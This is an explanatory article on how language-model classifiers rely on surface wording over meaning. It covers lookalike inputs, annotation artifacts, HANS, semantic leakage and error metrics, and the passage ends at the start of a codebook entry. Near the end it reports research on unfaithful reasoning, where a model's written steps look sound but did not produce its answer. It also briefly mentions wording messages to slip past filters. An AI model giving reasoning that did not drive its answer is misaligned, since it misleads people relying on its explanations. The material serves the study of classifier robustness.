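# When language models label text by its wording rather than its meaning: lookalike inputs, boundary cases and how to test for them

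## How a language model labels text, and what a surface cue is

Text classification means assigning each text in a collection to one of a fixed set of categories. Companies use it to route customer mail, platforms to find posts that break their rules, and social scientists to code interviews and speeches. In a related task, information extraction, a system reads a text and fills in fields such as a name, a date or an amount. Language models, which are programs trained to predict the next piece of a text, can do both. The correct answer in both tasks depends on what the text means, but most categories also have a typical vocabulary and layout, and a model can label most texts correctly by relying on those. The errors occur on texts that are worded like one category but belong to another because of what they mean.

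Suppose a mail-order shop sorts its incoming mail under two labels, "complaint" and "other". *Modeling the Severity of Complaints in Social Media* (2021) cites a 2008 system that did a similar job, using features of linguistic style to pick complaints out of company emails. Before choosing a model, the shop needs a definition of a complaint. *Automatically Identifying Complaints in Social Media* (Preoțiuc-Pietro, Găman and Aletras, 2019) takes a usable one from linguistics: "A complaint presents a state of affairs which breaches the writer's favorable expectation". This definition doesn't depend on tone, so a polite note that a necklace ordered over a week ago still hasn't arrived is a complaint, while an insult with no reason attached is not.

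Three mails arrive:

- "I can't complain about the delivery."
- "Great, another week without my parcel."
- "The parcel came on Thursday, not on Tuesday as promised. No problem for me, but you may want to correct the tracking page."

The "can't complain" mail contains the word "complain" but expresses satisfaction. The "Great" mail has no complaint word, but any reader who understands sarcasm will see the complaint. The Thursday mail is hard for a different reason, since two careful readers can disagree about it without either misreading it. One sees a broken promise, which the definition requires, while the other sees a writer who says outright that nothing is wrong and then offers some advice.

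### The kinds of system

The shop could build its sorter as a fine-tuned classifier. Someone labels a few thousand old emails by hand, and a developer trains a small pretrained language model further on them. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) used three such models, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. Each condenses a text into a list of numbers, and a final linear layer (the "classification head") multiplies those numbers by learned weights to get one score per label. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all labels.

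A prompted language model needs no training by the shop. The developer writes an instruction that names the labels and perhaps describes them, pastes in the mail, and reads the answer. Whether this is more accurate than using a fine-tuned model depends on the task. Valdes Gonzalez measured macro F1, an accuracy score that gives each class equal weight, and found Claude Sonnet 4.5 ahead of the best fine-tuned model on film reviews (96.5 against 94.8) but behind it on news topics (91.4 against 94.6). *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports a similar split. Prompted models matched or beat fine-tuned ones on sentiment, but most of them did worse on genre and topic. Stronger models have come out since, so the exact gaps may have changed. The difference in cost was much larger. Valdes Gonzalez estimated 5 to 33 dollars per million texts for the fine-tuned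 models and 192 to 2,702 dollars for the prompted ones.

A guard model is a classifier, usually placed between a chat system and its users, that marks prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. It can be fine-tuned or prompted. It differs from other classifiers in the consequences of its mistakes, since a wrong label either blocks a harmless request or lets a harmful one through.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads a text. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) studied linear probes, whose score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. A probe and the model's answer can disagree about the same text. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open-weight models and their chat-trained versions whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Probes on the activations separated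 the two groups well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round.

Extraction systems return fields instead of a single label. From the Thursday mail, the shop might want the promised day (Tuesday) and the actual day (Thursday). Filling each field means deciding which words count, so wording can mislead an extraction system in the same way. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) made small edits to test texts for several tasks and found that models which pick out names of people, places and organisations relied heavily on capital letters. Changing the capitalisation shifted measured correctness by an average of 11.5 points in that task, but by only 2.2 points in school mathematics problems.

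### From a prompt to a label

A prompted model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In each of its several dozen layers, it computes an internal state for every token, using only that token and the ones before it. The answer comes from the final layer's state at the last position. Laubrock points out that when the mail comes before the question, everything the model has computed about the mail has to reach the answer through the positions after the mail.

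At that last position, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A developer can turn these probabilities into a label in two ways, which *Beyond the Next Token* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares.

The developer can look only at the tokens that stand for permitted labels. Write *q(c)* for the probability that the model gives to label word *c* as the next token. The normalised probability is then

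P(c) = q(c) / (sum of q over all permitted labels)

and the label with the highest value wins. Suppose that for some mail the model gives 0.30 to "complaint", 0.10 to "other", and the remaining 0.60 to openers such as "This" or "The". Normalising gives 0.75 and 0.25. The 0.75 looks fairly decisive, and it conceals that more than half the probability went to tokens that are no label at all. (Whether mails with a score of 0.75 really turn out to be complaints three times in four is a matter of calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of correct answers.) Since a label word may consist of several tokens, developers often present the labels as a multiple-choice question and compare the probabilities of the answer tokens, which is how Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, tested prompted models on 22 datasets.

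The alternative is to let the model write a response and then search it for a label word. This lets the model explain or reason before it gives a label. But a program that searches for "complaint" will also find it in "This is not a complaint". The response is also only one of many the model could have written, so another run may produce a different label. Developers who use commercial services often have little choice but to use this method because, as Valdes Gonzalez notes, many of these services typically return either the text alone or likelihood figures that aren't comparable between providers.

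Both routes depend on the wording of the prompt. Qian and colleagues gave a model a text unrelated to any of the categories and asked for the next word. Because of English grammar, the model strongly favoured "tree" after "It is a" and "insect" after "It is an". They used models of the Llama 2 generation. A current chat model would probably handle this case, but it still produces labels by the same mechanism.

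### Surface cues and shortcuts

A surface cue is a feature of wording, format, length or naming that often accompanies a label but does not determine it. In Amazon product reviews, Klein found that negation words such as "not", "never" and "no" occur in 64% of the negative reviews and 30% of the positive ones. A rule that calls every review with a negation word negative, and every other review positive, would therefore be right 67% of the time on an even mix, without interpreting what the reviewers thought. First-person words like "I" and "my" occur in 66% of the negative reviews and 68% of the positive ones, so they are useless as a cue for sentiment in these reviews.

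Complaints also have surface cues. Preoțiuc-Pietro and colleagues measured how individual words correlated with complaints in 3,449 tweets, of which 1,971 were addressed to customer-service accounts and the rest were randomly sampled. "Not", "still" and "can't" were more common in complaints, while "thank", "love" and "great" were more common in tweets that weren't complaints. Each correlation was weak (the highest for any single word was 0.154). Yet a simple statistical model given only which words occurred, and not their order, labelled 79.8% of the tweets correctly, compared with 64.2% for always guessing the more common label. In the shop's mails, "can't" would count towards labelling the satisfied customer's mail "complaint", and "great" would count towards labelling the sarcastic one "other". "Week" would count slightly towards "complaint" in the sarcastic mail, since mentions of time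 were more common in complaints.

Word counts work even better for some categories. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that a model using only counts of words and word pairs reached an AUROC of 0.904 on toxicity, meaning that a random toxic text had a 90.4% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless one. It identifies sentiment as harder for this method because counts cannot capture "not bad" or sarcasm.

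A surface cue is a property of texts. A shortcut is a property of a model: it is the model's learned reliance on a surface cue in place of the meaning that defines the label. Training encourages shortcuts whenever the cue and the label go together in the examples, and ordinary accuracy figures can fail to reveal them. Klein shows this with a small piece of arithmetic, which carries over to the mail sorter. Let T be 1 for a complaint and 0 otherwise, let N be 1 if the mail contains a negation word and 0 otherwise, and compare two scores:

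- s₁ = T
- s₂ = T + 0.6 N

s₂ gives every complaint a score of 1 or 1.6, and every other mail 0 or 0.6. All complaints still rank above all other mails, so s₂ has the same perfect AUROC as s₁. But deleting a negation word lowers s₂ by 0.6, even when it doesn't change whether the mail is a complaint. With a cut-off of 0.5, every mail from a satisfied customer that contains "not" is labelled a complaint.

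Real probes behave like this. Klein trained probes to score the opinion of the service in restaurant reviews, using data where opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. Klein then rewrote only the opinion of the food and measured how far the service score moved, as a percentage of the distance between a good and a bad service review. Among probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best, the score moved by 54% to 83% in one language model and by 25% to 63% in another. Accuracy alone would not have shown which of these probes was least affected by the opinion of the food.

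Language models contain more than word statistics. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording. Probes on a Llama model's activations correctly identified a property of what each query required 79% of the time, while stronger methods that saw only the text got about 62%. Laubrock could read the truth of simple statements, with and without negation, almost perfectly from the activations of every model tested, but several models without chat training failed to use this information in their answers. So a model may well represent the meaning of "can't complain" somewhere even when it gives the wrong label.

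### Lookalike inputs and boundary cases

A lookalike input is a text whose wording suggests one category although it clearly belongs to another. The "can't complain" mail and the sarcastic one are both lookalikes, in opposite directions. "Clearly" means that anyone who reads the text and knows the category definitions would give it the same label, so a sorter that gives it a different one is wrong.

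The Thursday mail is a boundary case, meaning that it lies close to the line where the definition changes the label. Such a text may have one right label under a close reading of the rules, or several defensible ones. The shop's codebook contains the written definitions, inclusion rules and examples that fix what each label means. The shop could add a rule that a missed delivery date counts as a complaint even when the customer dismisses it, which would make this mail a complaint, though still a close call. Without such a rule, marking the sorter wrong on this mail mostly shows that its label differs from the personal preference of whoever wrote the answer key.

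People tell lookalikes from boundary cases by giving the text to several careful readers. If the readers agree and the classifier disagrees with them, the text is a lookalike or some simpler kind of error. If the readers split, it's probably a boundary case, or else the definition is vague. Even experts split fairly often. Preoțiuc-Pietro and colleagues had two experienced annotators label the same tweets after a practice round of 100, and they still had to settle disagreements by discussion. Otmakhova and colleagues let their annotators choose "Not sure" or "Neutral" and threw out the texts that received either label. The remaining texts give a clean test of lookalikes but don't test boundary cases.

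### Two opposite failures

A classifier can go wrong when a text changes in two ways. Its label may change although the meaning has not, or its label may stay although the meaning has changed. In symbols, let *f* be the classifier's label, *y* the correct label, and *x* and *x′* a text before and after an edit:

- the label changes when it should stay: y(x) = y(x′) but f(x) ≠ f(x′)
- the label stays when it should change: y(x) ≠ y(x′) but f(x) = f(x′)

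Niu and Bansal (2018) called these over-sensitivity and over-stability in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*. Researchers who study adversarial attacks use the terms excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance, which *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes as complementary failures of the same classifier.

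One shortcut can produce both. Suppose that the sorter simply looks for "complain". A customer who writes "I want to complain that my parcel is late" gets the right label, and one who writes "My parcel is late and I'm not happy about it" does not, though the two have said the same thing. Meanwhile "I can't complain about the delivery" and "I must complain about the delivery" both come out as complaints. (Two nearly identical texts with different correct labels form a contrast pair.)

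Very small edits can reveal over-sensitivity. *perturber* (2026) reports that answers changed after a doubled space, a typo or the swap of an easily confused word, in pairs that a separate model had judged equal in meaning. Swapping confusable words changed around fifty answers for each tested model but barely affected accuracy, because it made some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. Answers can also change when the text stays the same. *Safety-Flag* (2026), which tests language models as content moderators, reports that reversing the order of the answer options on an ethics benchmark switched Gemma-2-9B from mostly over-flagging to mostly under-flagging. Its over-flagging rate fell from 0.26 to 0.04, and its under-flagging rate rose from 0.06 to 0.46.

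Negation is an obvious way to test for over-stability. Otmakhova and colleagues inserted negations into school mathematics problems, often changing the correct answer, and checked whether models answered correctly before and after. Correctness changed in 12.8% of the problems on average, compared with 0.8% after spelling errors. Even for GPT-5, the steadiest model tested, the figure for negation was 7%.

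*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tests wording against meaning by comparing a sentence with a paraphrase that uses other words and a distractor that reuses the words but changes the meaning. For the shop, the sentence might be "My parcel never arrived", the paraphrase "The package I ordered hasn't come", and the distractor "My parcel never arrived late". A system that goes by meaning should place the paraphrase closer to the original sentence than the distractor. Shared words caused errors at all depths of the models tested, which matters for sorters that measure how similar a new email is to old ones.

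In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found that defences which teach a classifier to ignore small changes make it worse at noticing small changes that matter. They worked with images, and I'm not sure how strictly the result carries over to text. Niu and Bansal trained dialogue models on both edits that change the meaning and edits that don't, and got better results on the original task as well. The two findings are compatible because Tramèr and colleagues were describing defences that target only sensitivity.

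Adversarial mislabelling is getting a wrong label from a classifier with a lookalike input. The term covers both a fraudster who words a message to slip past a filter and a contented customer who writes "can't complain" without thinking about the classifier. Common usage is narrower, and Tramèr and colleagues describe adversarial examples as malicious inputs. The wider sense is more useful here because the classifier fails in the same way whatever the writer intended. Corrupted training labels are a different problem, in which someone has maliciously or carelessly attached wrong labels to the examples the classifier learns from. The remedy for that is to find and correct the labels, but a classifier can mislabel "can't complain" even when all its training labels are right.

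### Counting the errors

Suppose the shop takes 1,000 mails, has a careful reader label them, and compares the sorter's labels with the reader's. The counts are invented.

| | Reader: complaint | Reader: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sorter: complaint** | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| **Sorter: other** | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of mails marked as complaints that really are complaints (80 / 120, or 67%). Recall is the share of real complaints that the sorter found (80 / 100, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of other mails that the sorter wrongly marked (40 / 900, or 4.4%). The same 40 errors look much worse in precision than in the false positive rate, because precision is calculated over the 120 marked mails and the false positive rate over the 900 mails that aren't complaints. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here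 0.73, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class.

Plain accuracy is 94%, which sounds better than it is. A sorter that marked nothing as a complaint would reach 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how far the agreement exceeds what chance would give:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.94, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, which comes from the totals. The sorter uses the label "complaint" 12% of the time and the reader 10%, so by chance they would agree on "complaint" in 0.12 × 0.10 = 0.012 of cases and on "other" in 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.792, for a total of 0.804. This gives κ = 0.136 / 0.196, or about 0.69. The sorter that marks nothing as a complaint gets a kappa of 0. The same formula works for two human readers, and it gave 0.731 for the two annotators in the study by Preoțiuc-Pietro and colleagues. That figure is a useful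 yardstick, because we can hardly expect a sorter to agree with a reader much better than a second reader does.

These figures are averages over all incoming mail, and lookalikes are rare in most mail. If 30 of the 900 harmless mails contain "complain" in an innocent phrase and the sorter marks 24 of them, its false positive rate is 80% on those mails and 1.8% (16 / 870) on the rest. The overall rate of 4.4% (40 / 900) would be the same if the 40 errors had nothing in common.

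## Why models learn cues that stand in for meaning

Models learn many of their shortcuts from their training data. The best-documented case comes from natural language inference, a task in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. "Entailment" means the hypothesis must be true if the premise is true, "contradiction" means it must be false, and "neutral" means it could be either. The label describes how the two sentences relate, so a system that sees only one of them should do little better than guess.

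### Predicting the label from half of the pair

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested this on two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. They trained a simple classifier, which uses only words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses without the premises. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

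These cues come from how the datasets were made. Crowd workers received a premise and had to write three hypotheses for it, one per label, and they seem to have developed habits that made the work quicker. To contradict a premise, they often added a negation or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which rules out almost any other activity. To write an entailed sentence, they replaced a word like "dog" with "animal" or left words out. To write a neutral one, they added a reason or a purpose. Length also predicted the label to some extent, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

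Annotation artifacts are patterns that come from how people produced the data and have nothing to do with the task. Some of the artifacts in the SNLI dataset may come from a single example in its guidelines, which paired "Two dogs are running through a field" with the entailed sentence "There are animals outdoors". "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most strongly associated with entailment.

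Artifacts also inflate test scores. Gururangan and colleagues called a test pair easy if the hypothesis-only classifier got it right and hard if it didn't, and tested three stronger models that read both sentences. The best of them scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. It had clearly learned something beyond the cues, but much less than the overall score suggested. SNLI and MultiNLI were not unusual. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites work by Poliak and colleagues in which hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets.

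A model doesn't necessarily learn to rely on a cue in its training data, though. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) removed the premises from MultiNLI test pairs and found that the accuracy of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet dropped to between 35.2% and 35.8%, about the level of always choosing one label. An older type of network still got 45%. So the pretrained models weren't simply predicting the label from the hypothesis. But this test could miss a shortcut, because a model that relies heavily on negation when it has both sentences might still default to one label when the premise is missing, and would then score about 35% too.

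### HANS: when shared words mislead

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked for a shortcut that uses both sentences. They suspected that models assume entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. This gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words.

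Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), targets this rule and two narrower versions of it:

- **Lexical overlap:** the hypothesis uses words from the premise in any order, as in the example above.
- **Subsequence:** the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" doesn't entail "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" doesn't entail "The artist slept".

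McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each rule, five on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. They then tested four models trained on MultiNLI. The table gives the percentage of correct labels, with the HANS results in the order overlap, subsequence, constituent.

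| Model | MultiNLI test set | HANS, rule is right | HANS, rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72 | 99 / 100 / 97 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| ESIM (reads words in sequence) | 77 | 98 / 100 / 99 | 1 / 2 / 1 |
| SPINN (uses parse trees) | 67 | 96 / 96 / 93 | 2 / 6 / 11 |
| BERT (pretrained) | 84 | 95 / 99 / 98 | 16 / 4 / 16 |

Models that always followed the rules would produce almost exactly these figures. The sentences are fairly hard for people too, and crowd workers got only 76% right. But their accuracy was nearly the same whether the answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so they weren't using the same rules. Three annotators with training in linguistics got 97% right.

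The results could reflect a weakness in the models or a lack of evidence in the training data. SPINN did better than DA and ESIM on the subsequence and constituent cases after training on the same data, so model design matters somewhat. McCoy and colleagues nevertheless attributed the results mainly to the data. Earlier research had shown that BERT does well on grammatical tasks that require telling subjects from objects, yet it got 0% on pairs like "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-style examples to the training set, about 8% of its original size, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%.

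BERT hadn't necessarily learned grammar from these examples. In another run, McCoy and colleagues left passive sentences that do entail their hypothesis out of the training data, and BERT got every one of those wrong when tested. It had still seen many passives labelled "non-entailment", and had probably replaced its old shortcut with a new one, that a passive premise means "non-entailment".

### Should any single word predict the label?

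In the shop's mail, "still" is more common in complaints than elsewhere, and a sorter that uses this difference is not obviously wrong to do so. But Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that, for complex language-understanding tasks, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They define a competency problem as a task in which p(y | xᵢ), the probability of label *y* given that feature *xᵢ* is present, is the same for every label, so for every word it is 1/2 with two labels and 1/3 with three.

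The paper's argument is about what a competent reader does. "Amazing" occurs mostly in positive film reviews, but it can also be negated or sarcastic, so a reader checks the rest of the sentence to see how the words combine before deciding what it means. A model that gains accuracy from "amazing" alone has learned how often reviewers use the word in positive reviews, not how to interpret the sentence.

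Gardner and colleagues accept that facts about reviewers are useful, and that exploiting the correlation makes sense if the goal is only to classify film reviews accurately. The shop's sorter would likewise lose information if it ignored "still". The competency standard is therefore more convincing as a requirement for test data than as a description of real mail. If single words predict the labels in a test set, nobody can tell from a high score whether the model understood the texts or relied on those words.

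Gardner and colleagues also give a simple model of how such correlations arise. Suppose that "amazing" would occur equally often in positive and negative texts, but whoever collects the data discards a negative text containing it with probability *r* and draws another. For every positive text with "amazing", the collector then keeps 1 − *r* negative ones. The share of positive texts among those with the word becomes

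1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With *r* = 0.2, the share is 55.6% instead of 50%. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the share unchanged and only reduces the random variation around it. Larger datasets therefore contain more words with a detectable link to a label.

To find these words, Gardner and colleagues compute

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

*n* is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that carry a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information. The statistic z is the difference between the two shares, measured in standard errors. For example, if a dataset has three equally common labels, p₀ is 1/3. If a word occurs in 900 texts and 45% of them have the same label, the numerator is 0.45 − 0.333 = 0.117, the denominator is √(0.222 / 900) = 0.0157, and z is about 7.4. By chance, about 300 of the 900 texts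 would have that label, with a standard deviation of about 14, but 405 do.

Anyone who tests thousands of words will find some high values by luck. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words from SNLI and divided their 1% significance level by that number, which puts the cut-off at a z of about 5. The word in the example passes easily. If it occurred in only 90 texts with the same 45%, z would be 2.3 and the word would not pass. On the other hand, a word in 90,000 texts would pass with just 34.2% of them under one label. So a high z shows that a link is real, and says little about how strong it is. (The shop, where only a tenth of the mail consists of complaints, would have to balance its labels first or set p₀ to 0.1.)

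Many of the words that Gardner and colleagues found are very common and lean only slightly towards one label. "For" and "to" had the highest z for "neutral", and "there" had the highest for "entailment". To see whether such weak links affect models, they gave trained models single words as input. For a model trained on SNLI, words with a high z raised the average probability of the associated label by 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points compared with words with a low z. For a model trained on a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2.2 points. A single word is a very unnatural input, as they acknowledge, and the effect may differ in a full sentence.

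### Why training rewards the cue

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, which measures how wrong the model is on average over the training examples. The usual loss for each example is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Learning a cue that is right most of the time reduces this average quickly, and learning the exceptions may reduce it only slightly further.

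Once a model has learned the lexical overlap cue, learning what the sentences mean would reduce its training loss very little. Among MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. If the model only has to predict whether a pair is entailment or not, giving entailment a probability of 1/3 on all 2,419 of these pairs results in an average loss of 1.02 on them. If it learns the cue and gives entailment a probability of 0.89, the loss falls to 0.34. To remove the remaining 0.34, it would have to work out who did what to whom in every sentence, which would reduce the average loss over the whole training set by only another 0.002.

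The exceptions don't provide clear evidence against the rule. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can label those pairs correctly by learning a second cue, that negation only in the premise means contradiction, and keep the original rule.

Gardner and colleagues add that more than one rule fits the data because randomly collected texts almost never include two that differ by one word and have different labels. A model can therefore fit the data without learning that one word can change the label, and a learning method that prefers simple rules will tend to produce a rule under which small edits rarely change it. This can produce the over-stability described earlier, where "can't complain" and "must complain" receive the same label.

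### When the shape of a sentence suggests the answer

A prompted language model may never have been trained on labelled mail from the shop, in which case artifacts in such a dataset can't cause its errors. But it learned to predict the next token by minimising the same kind of average loss over far more text, and later training on instructions added its own regularities.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied one such cue, the link between a sentence's pattern and its topic. A pattern here is a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb. "Where is Paris located?" has this pattern, and so does the nonsense sentence "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" A model they trained still answered "France" to the nonsense sentence.

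For a controlled test, they took facts from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or what genre a work belongs to, and gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern. All the patterns expressed only a vague association, as in "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". They trained OLMo-2 models of three sizes on about 21,600 such examples, then tested the models with the original wording, synonyms, words of opposite meaning, and paraphrases that had a different pattern. In each case they compared the fact's own pattern with one from another kind of fact. The table gives the share of correct completions for the instruction-tuned models, first with the fact's own pattern and then with the other kind's pattern.

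| Model size (parameters) | Original wording | Synonyms | Opposite meaning | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.53 → 0.44 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.75 → 0.63 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 → 0.40 | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.93 → 0.56 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

With the familiar pattern, the models gave the usual answer even when the words had the opposite meaning. Borrowed patterns reduced accuracy on the original wording by 41 to 54 points, with the largest drop in the largest model. However, the design favours this outcome, because every sentence expressed the same vague association. The pattern was therefore one of the few signs of which fact the model should supply, and learning it was sensible. The experiment shows that models readily learn such a link when the data contain one, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training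 data do.

Shaib and colleagues therefore also tested finished models on tasks from a public instruction dataset, including sentiment classification of tweets. When they replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 with familiar patterns and 0.48 with unfamiliar ones, and GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. Llama-4-Maverick scored 0.33 with both. Without access to the training data, they counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with its original wording. A model that failed with the original wording will probably do badly with synonyms too, whatever the reason, so unfamiliarity may not fully explain the gaps. Shaib and colleagues also call the GPT-4o and Llama results speculative, because they couldn't confirm that those models had been trained on the dataset.

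### Associations that leak from irrelevant words

GPT-4o completed "He likes koalas. His favorite food is" with "eucalyptus leaves". *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024), by Gonen and colleagues, calls this semantic leakage, in which a word in the prompt influences the answer through its associations even though it is irrelevant to the question. The literal meaning of an idiom can also leak, so "gave him the green light" can bring the colour green into the text that follows.

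*Guilt by Association* (2026) tested whether the koala answer is just a reasonable guess about an odd prompt, since the model knows only that the man likes koalas. It used 246 concepts in three versions: one with pronouns, one with the same name in both sentences, and one with two different names, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". The leakage persisted with two different names, so the model can't just be guessing from what it knows about Michael.

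Leakage can affect tone as well as content. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) reports that emotionally charged but irrelevant context shifts the sentiment of what a model writes. A model might therefore be more likely to mislabel a message thanking the shop for funeral flowers as a complaint. However, these studies examined text that models wrote freely, and a model's output can vary less when it only chooses between two labels.

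Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, found a similar effect in yes-or-no answers. They asked seven open models whether a short list contains a given item, for example whether "North" is in a list of the four card suits. They used 22 sets of four words or numbers and phrased the question in thousands of ways, some in English and some as Python code, which produced more than 60 million prompts in total. Accuracy ranged from 94.7% to 99.9%, so the models still made hundreds of thousands of errors on a task that is trivial for people.

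Some of those errors depended on what the words meant, although meaning should have made no difference. When Hergert and colleagues removed an item from a set of four and asked whether the remaining three included it, the models wrongly said yes in 1.16% of cases on average, compared with 0.75% when the item came from an unrelated set. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 1.54% and 0.59%. A missing fourth suit seems to belong with the other three, and this made some models more likely to report that it was there. For simple English questions, however, sets of related words generally led to fewer errors than sets of unrelated ones.

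### Do larger models and step-by-step reasoning solve the problem?

BERT and the other models in the inference studies are tiny by current standards, and the evidence is mixed on whether increasing model size fixes the problem. Shaib and colleagues found no benefit between 1 and 13 billion parameters, except that larger models handled paraphrases better in the familiar setting. On leakage, *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Smilga that found larger models leak more. In the list experiment, the two 70-billion-parameter models no longer answered yes more often for related items. But their overall accuracy, about 99.5%, was no better than that of the 8-billion-parameter model and lower than the 99.9% of a 32-billion-parameter model from another family. One of the two correctly answered that "East" was not in a list of three suits, but got it wrong when two of the suits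 swapped places.

All seven of those models are now fairly old, and Hergert and colleagues told them to answer with a single word, which ruled out written reasoning. Shaib and colleagues didn't test reasoning models either. Such models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which could help in principle, because a model that spells out who paid whom has to take word order into account.

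Step-by-step reasoning only helps if the answer depends on the steps. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems of the form (a − b) × c, where the model should work out the bracket before multiplying. For some values of *c*, most obviously zero, a model can often guess the result without working out the bracket. Throughout training, the models skipped the intermediate step more often on those problems. The task was artificial, but *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes similar behaviour more widely. It reports, for example, that models doing arithmetic without written steps often treat the order of the numbers as irrelevant even when it matters, much as the models tested on HANS ignored word order.

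A model's written steps may also look sound when they didn't produce its answer. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) defines shortcut reasoning as a case where a model gives a plausible chain of steps and a correct answer, but fails once someone removes a hint from the prompt. By this definition, reading the explanation isn't enough to tell whether the model took a shortcut. The shop would have to remove the suspected cue and run the mail through the model again.

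Developers often train reasoning models and agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and can create new shortcuts. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained an agent that could search the web or run Python code, and placed an otherwise meaningless tag in some of the factual questions, where searching is useful. When the same tag later appeared in maths problems, the agent searched much more. The study's measure of unnecessary searches rose by 39.2 on one set of school problems and 19.9 on a harder set. In a matching experiment, placing code-related tags in the maths training problems had almost no effect. During training, the agent had improved steadily on the factual questions but barely at all on the maths. This fits the account of training above, since an agent has little chance to connect a cue with success on problems where it isn't improving.

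Results for newer commercial models are less uniform. GPT-5 was the steadiest model in the negation test by Otmakhova and colleagues, but it wasn't immune, which suggests that better models reduce the problem without removing it. In *On the difficulty of producing good linguistic lies*, Catalán Gris and Gerdes describe errors that surface cues don't seem to explain. They gave GPT-5.2 235 true statements from articles on syntax, along with a false version of each. It recognised 92% of the false statements but accepted only 52% of the true ones. The wording of the false statements doesn't seem to have given them away, since the best simple classifier they trained to pick them out reached only 51.2%, about chance. Adding an explicit "not" to the false statements didn't help GPT-5.2. Catalán Gris and Gerdes conclude that the model was cautious and tended to reject whatever it couldn't confirm.

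However, their check for cues used only 88 statements, few enough that a cue worth several points of accuracy could go unnoticed. They had also chosen the 88 so that negations were equally common in true and false statements, which meant the classifiers couldn't have used negation as a cue even if it was one in the full set.

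## Writing the definition and checking that the model applies it

The shop's one-sentence definition of a complaint didn't settle how to label the Thursday mail, so the shop needs a fuller codebook. A usable codebook states what each label includes and excludes, names the category most easily confused with it, and gives a rule for each known boundary case. The shop also has to check that the model applies the codebook, because a model can return mostly correct labels without using the definitions.

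### A codebook entry for "complaint"

Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, propose a format for codebook entries that suits both human readers and prompts. The shop could fill it in like this:

- **Label:** COMPLAINT
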